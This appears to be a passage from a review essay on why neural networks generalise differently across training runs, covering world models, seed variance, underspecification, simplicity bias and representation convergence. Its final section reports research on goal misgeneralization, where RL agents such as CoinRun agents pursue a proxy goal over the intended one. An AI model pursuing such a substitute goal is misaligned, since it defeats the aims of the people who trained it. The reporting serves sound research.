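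Evolved picture networks also preserved the rest of the image better than SGD networks during repeated training on one part. Most of the new targets came from sweeping a single weight in the evolved network, which could have favored it. But on the skull with the opening mouth, that weight was not among those that training changed most. The advantage also appeared on two targets made in an image-editing program, although not every such target worked. Lehman and Stanley are two of the four researchers behind the original hypothesis, so this is not an independent replication.

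### Taxi routes and an impossible map

Researchers test larger networks in environments whose rules they know exactly. They check whether the network has a world model, an internal representation of the environment's possible states and the moves between them. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote each taxi route as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, and trained transformers to predict the next direction. They trained one model on shortest routes, one on shortest routes on maps with randomly altered street lengths, and one on random walks.

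Almost every predicted turn was legal, and 97 per cent of the routes from the shortest-route model were the shortest possible. But a legal next move is weak evidence that a model has learned a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 that has seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. Every column is legal until it is full, so a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes legal moves in more than 99 per cent of positions.

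They therefore tested longer continuations. The compression score measures whether the model accepts the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination, as it should. Some continuations are legal from one state but not from another, and the distinction score measures the share of these that the model identifies correctly. A model with a perfect map would score 1 on both. Vafa and colleagues also replaced some of the model's turns with random legal ones to simulate detours.

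| Training routes | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 75% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered street lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% | 74% |

They then tried to reconstruct the street map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk model. The reconstructed map needed streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When they inserted random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors, the reconstruction was much closer to the real map, so they concluded that the model's map was incoherent.

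In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the random-walk model. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the model's internal activity at least 90 per cent of the time. They also edited that activity to represent the taxi at a different intersection. For 94 per cent of the intersections they tested, the model then usually chose the correct turn for the new position.

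Beckmann and colleagues argue that the model goes wrong because it loses track of its position on the map. It represents about 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns in a space of a few hundred dimensions. On long routes, the pattern for the true position weakens and the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, so the model may choose a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. When the researchers strengthened the correct pattern, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. These errors are systematic, which may be why random errors at the same rate distorted the reconstructed map less.

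The repair was only partial, since a gap in the compression score remains. The defence also covers only the random-walk model. With the same method, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the position at only 13 per cent of intersections in the shortest-route model and 17 per cent in the model trained with altered street lengths. The latter has the same architecture and size as the random-walk model, so the training routes probably account for much of the difference. Random walks reach each intersection in many more ways, and the random-walk data set was also about three times as large.

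### Board games and planetary orbits

Board-game models also learn more from varied data. Freeborn's *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* cites an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of Othello moves without showing it the board. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and editing this representation changed its moves accordingly. Vafa and colleagues applied their 2024 tests to two Othello models. The one trained on synthetic games scored well on compression and distinction, and its play stayed almost perfectly legal even after forced detours. The one trained on championship games scored poorly and failed as soon as detours began.

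In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model uses the correct structure when it learns something new. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the positions of the planets. Its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in new orbits. They then trained it further to predict gravitational force, which Newton's law gives as

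F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

The model predicted the forces poorly on orbits from our solar system after seeing 1 per cent of the correct values. In a larger test, Vafa and colleagues trained it on 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and none resembled Newton's law. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The program found the correct law every time when it was applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

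This comparison is uneven because the comparison model received the planet's mass, which is part of the formula, directly. The positions contain little information about that mass, since a light planet's orbit barely depends on it. Missing masses can't explain the whole result, because three of the five formulas also omit distance, which the positions do reveal. But formula searches can return arbitrary results when the predictions are poor, so the five formulas are better evidence that the model had no usable law of force than that it had learned five separate laws.

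The 2025 study also complicates the favourable Othello result. When Vafa and colleagues trained sequence models to reconstruct the board, the models often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. On other new tasks, they tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. This is a natural shortcut for a model originally trained to predict moves, but a model that uses it could still have a detailed map. The random-walk taxi model also gives similar patterns to intersections with the same legal turns. Beckmann and colleagues found that this makes its errors less harmful, because a turn that is legal at the mistaken position is often legal at the true one.

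### Arithmetic from many heuristics

Kumar and colleagues give an example of fractured behaviour in GPT-3, a language model from 2020. It correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three out of three attempts, but answered 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time, even though the kind of object should not affect the sum.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that language models do arithmetic with what they call a "bag of heuristics", many units that each respond to a limited numerical pattern. One unit, for example, responds when the result lies between 4 and 6 and raises the scores of answers such as "5" and "05". Several such units can together produce an exact answer. For 47 + 36, some might raise the scores of answers in the eighties and others the scores of answers that end in 3, and only 83 is in both groups.

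A network can therefore be highly accurate without using the procedure children learn at school. The modular-addition networks also combine partial clues, but their clues apply to every pair of numbers. A heuristic for a limited range doesn't help outside it, so a collection of such heuristics can leave some inputs uncovered.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that visible signs of fracture become subtle or disappear in larger models. A later model could add correctly because it learned a general rule or because it has a more complete set of heuristics. We cannot tell which from its accuracy, even if its output is perfect, as it was for the skull.

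### When the loss favours the wrong network

An orderly network and a disordered one can have the same loss on the skull, but on some formal languages an inferior network has a lower standard loss than a better one. A formal language is a set of strings defined by an exact rule, such as any number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory, can get this language right at every length by adding 1 for each a, subtracting 1 for each b and stopping when the count returns to zero.

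Lan, Abudy, Katzir, Chemla and co-workers built perfect networks by hand for several such tasks and studied them in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) and *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025). In the 2025 paper, training that started from the perfect networks and penalized either the absolute or the squared weights made every network worse on test strings. The perfect networks were not local minima of either penalized objective.

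One reason is that the training sample is finite. Suppose a random process writes another a with probability 0.7 after each a, and the longest training string has 15 a's. The perfect network gives the b after the fifteenth a its true probability of 0.3, which adds −log 0.3, or about 1.20, to the total loss. A network that always predicts b after 15 a's avoids this loss, so it fits the training data better, but it fails on every longer string.

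Penalties on the weights can make the problem worse. Suppose the network multiplies its count by a weight w before each addition or subtraction. Counting is exact only at w = 1, but the penalty pushes w lower. At w = 0.99, the count still ends within 0.09 of zero for strings of up to three a's followed by equally many b's, so training on short strings might not reveal the problem. But after ten a's and only nine b's, the count is down to 0.09, and the network would stop one b too early.

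The minimum description length principle uses a different objective, the number of bits needed to write down the network plus the number needed to encode the training data with the network's predictions. If weights are fractions, 1 takes fewer digits to write than 99/100. The special rule for 15 a's would save about 1.7 bits on that one string, but describing the extra parts of the network would take far more. The 2024 paper found that a hand-built network was at an optimum of this objective. In the 2025 experiments, a search by random mutation and selection tended to preserve the perfect networks or simplify them.

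A better optimiser would not correct the flaw in the standard loss, because it would fit the quirks of the sample more closely. The 2025 paper suggests that gradient descent may succeed on such tasks only because it minimises the loss imperfectly. More data would help, but every finite sample has a longest string. The description-length objective has a practical drawback, since the number of bits changes in jumps and gives gradient descent no slope to follow. The 2024 paper cautions that its search around the hand-built network was not exhaustive, so a network with a shorter description but worse performance might exist elsewhere.

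### Whether unification depends on special conditions

Freeborn argues that patchworks are the default because flexible networks can fit the same data in many ways, small local corrections tend to find partial solutions before general ones, and reorganising a patchwork that already fits the data would do little to lower the loss. On his account, a network usually finds a unified solution only if there is sustained pressure towards compression and the task has a simple regularity that the architecture can represent. He presents this as a tendency and does not claim that the list of conditions is complete.

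The SGD skull fits this account well. Its symmetry is a simple regularity, and the evolved network shows that the architecture can represent it, but the pixel loss doesn't reward a shared representation. Yet the evolved network became orderly without an explicit penalty for complexity. Selection among variants and growth from smaller networks apparently had the same effect as such a penalty.

The taxi models suggest broad training data as a condition that Freeborn does not list. Networks of the same size, trained on the same objective, learned a detailed map from random walks but only a weak one from near-shortest routes. Broad data may help because it makes separate rules for familiar routes less useful. This is compatible with Freeborn's argument, since broad data makes patchworks harder to fit, but it means the data can favour a general solution without an additional penalty.

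Freeborn treats weight decay as pressure towards simplicity, which is reasonable for modular addition. But in formal languages that require exact counting, a penalty on large weights can push the network away from the simple rule, while a penalty on description length favours it. An account of compression therefore needs to specify a measure of simplicity that suits the task.

Freeborn also overstates how stable a patchwork is. He writes that networks trained on modular arithmetic without weight decay memorise indefinitely, but Power and colleagues' best-known network eventually generalised without it. A patchwork can last a long time and still eventually disappear.

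Because the list of conditions is open, one can explain almost any result afterwards by adding another condition. A fairer test would keep the task, data and architecture fixed and change only the pressure towards regular structure. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, came close to this. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the first network's hidden activity, and penalised the first network when that activity was hard to reconstruct. With this penalty, the first network learned more regular features for Picbreeder's butterfly while drawing almost the same picture. On division modulo 97, the fastest version reached 99 per cent accuracy on held-out pairs in about a twelfth of the steps that weight decay alone required. The network with weight decay alone also reached that accuracy, after about 79,000 steps in one typical run, so on this task the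 penalty only made the general rule appear sooner.

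## Whether repeated runs reach the same solution

Repeating a training run with different random seeds tests how reliably local updates find a good solution. The seed is a number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the training examples, while the data, architecture and loss stay the same across runs. If training reliably led to one good solution, the runs would behave alike even on inputs where the training data don't determine the output. If the runs disagree on such inputs, the solution each one reached depended on chance. Agreement is less conclusive, because every run might reach the same bad solution.

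An ordinary test set can miss such disagreement. For example, when gradient descent fits a cubic to the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), it ends at the perfect fit nearest to the starting weights, so different starts give different cubics that agree exactly at those three points. If each starting weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the standard deviation of the predictions is only 0.1 at x = 0.5, but 1.6 at x = 3 and 192 at x = 10.

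### One hundred runs of the same fine-tuning

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found the same pattern in a language model. They fine-tuned BERT, an early transformer, 100 times on MNLI, a dataset where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small added classifier and the order of the examples.

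They then tested all 100 models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that require attention to sentence structure. For example, "The judge thanked the pilot" does not imply "The pilot thanked the judge", although the two sentences contain the same words. A model that treats shared words as a sign of implication gets such pairs wrong. The table shows percentage accuracy on MNLI and on five kinds of HANS pair where this shortcut fails. Guessing would score 50 per cent on the HANS pairs.

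| Test | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, new pairs | 83.6 | 84.8 | 84 |
| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 |
| Prepositional phrase | 4 | 76 | 41 |
| Relative clause | 9 | 67 | 33 |
| Conjunction | 12 | 72 | 45 |
| Passive | 0 | 4 | 1 |

On MNLI, two models gave the same label to an average of 93.1 per cent of the pairs. On the five HANS types combined, accuracy ranged from 5 to 55 per cent across runs. But on the passive pairs, all 100 runs agreed on the wrong answer almost every time.

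McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss surface has many local minima that attract training equally. Runs can also reach different solutions when the minima are connected. The cubic's perfect fits form one unbroken line, and the seed determines where on that line training ends.

Small differences between runs on a standard test often mean little, because two equally good models can get different scores by making mistakes on different examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this effect from real differences in quality, using 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of a smaller and a larger BERT on another sentence-pair task. For the smaller model, the standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 with unlimited test data. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of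 its variation reflected real differences in quality. The spread on HANS is far too wide to be explained by which examples the test contains.

### Underspecification

A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for this problem in image recognition, medicine and language processing.

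Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with different random seeds. Accuracy on ordinary new images averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images it averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A larger classifier, pretrained on far more images and fine-tuned 30 times, had standard deviations of 0.09 points on ordinary images and 1.9 points on images with altered contrast. Some changes affected the spread much less, such as altered brightness, where the standard deviation for ResNet-50 was 0.3 points.

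Choosing the run with the highest accuracy on ordinary images would not have solved the problem. For both classifiers, that accuracy was only weakly correlated with accuracy on the corrupted images, and the data were consistent with no correlation.

D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned ten copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies differed more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two copies assigned similarly reliable probabilities for every familiar camera type, but their reliability clearly differed for the new one. In an experiment with BERT, D'Amour and colleagues found that results on tests like HANS also depend on the pretraining seed, which McCoy and colleagues had kept fixed.

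Underspecification is different from a flaw that improves performance on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks help predict the diagnosis in the training data, so every run would probably use them.

### Newer language models

Fine-tuning still gives variable results in much larger models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three runs, with different seeds, that trained a model with 35 billion weights to reason in Greek. Accuracy varied more between seeds than after any change to the data or training recipe in the study. The share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3 to 41 per cent. Yet the model always reasoned in Greek, and the average length of its reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. Three runs are too few to measure the spread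 precisely. The estimated standard deviation of accuracy is 4.4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

Safety can also vary between runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares 150 checkpoints from two base models. Models fine-tuned with the same data and settings but different seeds received different scores for harmful output.

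Pretraining appears more repeatable, at least on average measures. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers 50 pretraining runs of language models with 14 to 410 million weights, and reports highly consistent training across seeds apart from some outlier runs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measures how much next-token probabilities differed between runs. The runs became more alike early in training, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never did. The runs also agreed more on frequent words than on rare ones, so an average over ordinary text can hide disagreement on unusual inputs.

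*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that the training loss of 80 language-model runs clustered around a single value. But on synthetic tasks with longer inputs than those in training, performance across random seeds fell into several distinct clusters.

### How the data affect agreement

The training data can determine both which rule a network learns and whether different runs learn the same one. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, so "The bird that can't fly can swim" becomes "Can the bird that can't fly swim?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence and produces "Can't the bird that fly can swim?" Every question in the training data fit both rules.

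The training data also included sentences that the model only had to copy. None of the 50 runs learned the correct rule when these sentences never had a clause in the middle, like the one about the bird, but most runs learned it when all of them had one. Accuracy on new sentences of the kind seen in training was 100 per cent in every case.

When trained on a mixture of sentence types, some runs settled on one rule and others kept switching between rules. The runs that settled ended at either 100 or 0 per cent accuracy on sentences where the rules differ. When 10 per cent of the copied sentences favoured the simple rule, both outcomes occurred. Qin and colleagues also found that data with few sentence structures led runs to memorise, while more varied data led them to commit to a general rule, though not always the correct one.

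### Paths between separately trained networks

Two networks can have very different weights and still compute the same function, because reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the output. A layer of 512 neurons has more than 10^1166 possible orders. Comparing raw weights therefore exaggerates how much two runs differ.

For example, one network might compute |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), with input weights 1 and −1. Another might have the same two neurons in the opposite order, with input weights −1 and 1. Halfway between them, both input weights are zero, so the output is zero for every x. The loss therefore rises along the straight line between two perfect solutions. Researchers call this rise a loss barrier. Here it disappears once we reorder the second network's neurons to match the first's.

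Spare neurons can also provide a path around a barrier. If a third neuron has an output weight of zero, its input weight can change without affecting the function. Once that input weight is set to 1, the first neuron's output weight can be gradually transferred to the third. The first neuron can then take over from the second, and the second from the third. The original pair has now swapped roles, and the function has stayed the same throughout. Researchers have also found curved paths of low loss between separately trained image classifiers, a property called mode connectivity.

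Two networks joined by a low-loss path can still behave differently. The straight line between the cubics with c = 0 and c = 10 has zero loss throughout, yet their predictions at x = 3 are 3 and 63. In other cases, loss barriers do separate networks that behave differently. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a study in which Juneja and colleagues grouped McCoy's 100 BERT models by whether low-loss paths connect them. These groups nearly matched those based on the models' success on the word-overlap pairs.

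Runs tend to separate early in training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made tiny changes to otherwise identical runs. During an initial chaotic phase, even extremely small changes reliably sent the runs towards different minima, but this effect faded quickly as training went on. They measured the distances and barriers between runs both before and after matching the order of the neurons, so they did not rely on raw weights alone.

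### Whether representations converge

Researchers can also compare networks by their representations, the lists of numbers that a hidden layer produces for each input. According to Huh and colleagues' Platonic representation hypothesis (2024), these representations become more alike as models improve, even when the models differ in architecture, training data and kind of input. The models might be converging on a shared description of the world. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but notes that researchers disagree about what the models are converging towards.

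Wider networks can get higher similarity scores by chance. A common score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how similar each pair of inputs is in one network's activations with how similar it is in the other's. If two networks produce independent Gaussian activations for 1,000 inputs, their CKA is about d/(d + 1,000), where d is the width of the layers. This is 0.09 for a width of 100 and 0.80 for a width of 4,000.

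Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by shuffling the data to estimate the score expected by chance. After the correction, the apparent convergence on global measures largely disappeared. Networks still agreed substantially on which inputs are close neighbours, but not on the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the global and local measures also differ in what they compare, which makes the contrast hard to interpret.

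In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that the correction may have removed the global trend, because it was applied to the highest score over many pairs of layers. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. The hypothesis is therefore better supported for agreement about neighbours than for global convergence.

Even networks with identical representations can behave differently. Suppose the last hidden layer of two networks represents the colour and shape of an object in the same way, and every training object is either a red cube or a blue ball. If one network's output layer uses only the colour and the other's uses only the shape, they give the same answers on the training data but disagree on every blue cube. Networks can also give the same answers by different means, as those that use the clock and pizza algorithms do when computing sums.

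*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similar gap in language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Their representations were alike mainly in the layers before the model's answer is fixed, and most alike on hard problems, where reasoning failed. Untrained models had a CKA similarity of 0.864, and trained ones 0.612, so some of the similarity came from the architecture rather than training.

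### When every run takes the same shortcut

Runs sometimes agree because training reliably favours the simplest feature that predicts the label. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with inputs of 50 numbers, any one of which could predict the label perfectly. A single threshold separated the classes on the first number, while the classes alternated in five bands on each of the other 49.

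Researchers tested which features a trained network used by replacing a feature's values with values from randomly chosen examples. Scrambling the first number, the simple feature, reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the others had no effect. The same kinds of network could learn the complex features, since they reached 100 per cent accuracy when the simple one was absent.

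One experiment used images with a handwritten digit above a photograph. One class combined a zero with a car, and the other a one with a truck. Four standard image classifiers trained on these images relied entirely on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

Early gradients help explain the preference for simple features, because they favour inputs that individually correlate with the label, as they do for targets that training learns in stages. This correlation is high for a feature with one threshold but zero for a symmetric banded feature, where, for example, an input of 0 means one class and inputs of −1 and 1 are equally common in the other. Once the network fits the data with the simple feature, little error remains to drive learning of the other features. Shah and colleagues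 prove that a network with one hidden layer learns the simple feature almost exclusively in one such case.

The shortcut can also reduce accuracy on ordinary new data. When the simple feature could predict only 95 per cent of the labels and the banded features could predict all of them, the networks still used the simple one. They scored about 95 per cent on new examples and more than 98 per cent on the training set, so they must have memorised many of the exceptions. Averaging the outputs of independently trained networks did not make the predictions depend on the banded features, because every network ignored them.

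*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) disputes part of this result. Its analysis of the highest-ranked components of networks trained on the combined images finds that the networks generally do pick up information from the photograph. A network may therefore contain information about a feature that has no visible effect on its answers.

More data can help move a network beyond a simple feature if that feature makes mistakes. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) compares training to minimising description length. A rule that is wrong on 5 per cent of examples needs about 0.29 extra bits per example to record the errors. If a perfect rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe, it gives a shorter total description after about 3,500 examples. In the paper's experiments, networks moved from simple to complex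 features in the predicted order. But if the simple feature is perfect on the training data, there are no errors to record, and more data of the same kind does not favour a more complex one.

### Agents that run past the coin

The same ambiguity can affect which goal a system appears to pursue. In reinforcement learning, a network (the agent) chooses actions, and training makes actions that lead to reward more likely. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues studied agents that keep their skills in a new setting but behave as if they had a goal other than the intended one.

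In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The coin was the only source of reward, but it was always at the right end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. This behaviour was consistent across seeds.

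The researchers also tested whether the agent was heading for the end wall or simply moving right. When they made the wall passable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. However, the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimate just before the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chooses actions.

Agents trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In another maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. The training data did not show whether colour or shape mattered, so either choice was consistent with it.

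Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. So few levels can matter because both rules earn the same reward in all the others. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. The maze agents needed more variety, and kept using location as a guide until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

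Training can also make better use of a few informative levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes methods that more often select levels with high regret, meaning a large gap between the best possible reward and what the agent currently earns. An agent that goes to the usual corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere. In one maze task, these methods produced the intended behaviour when only 1 per cent of the available levels distinguished the two goals, while random sampling failed at that share. If no level distinguishes the goals, both earn the same reward everywhere, so selecting levels by regret does not help.
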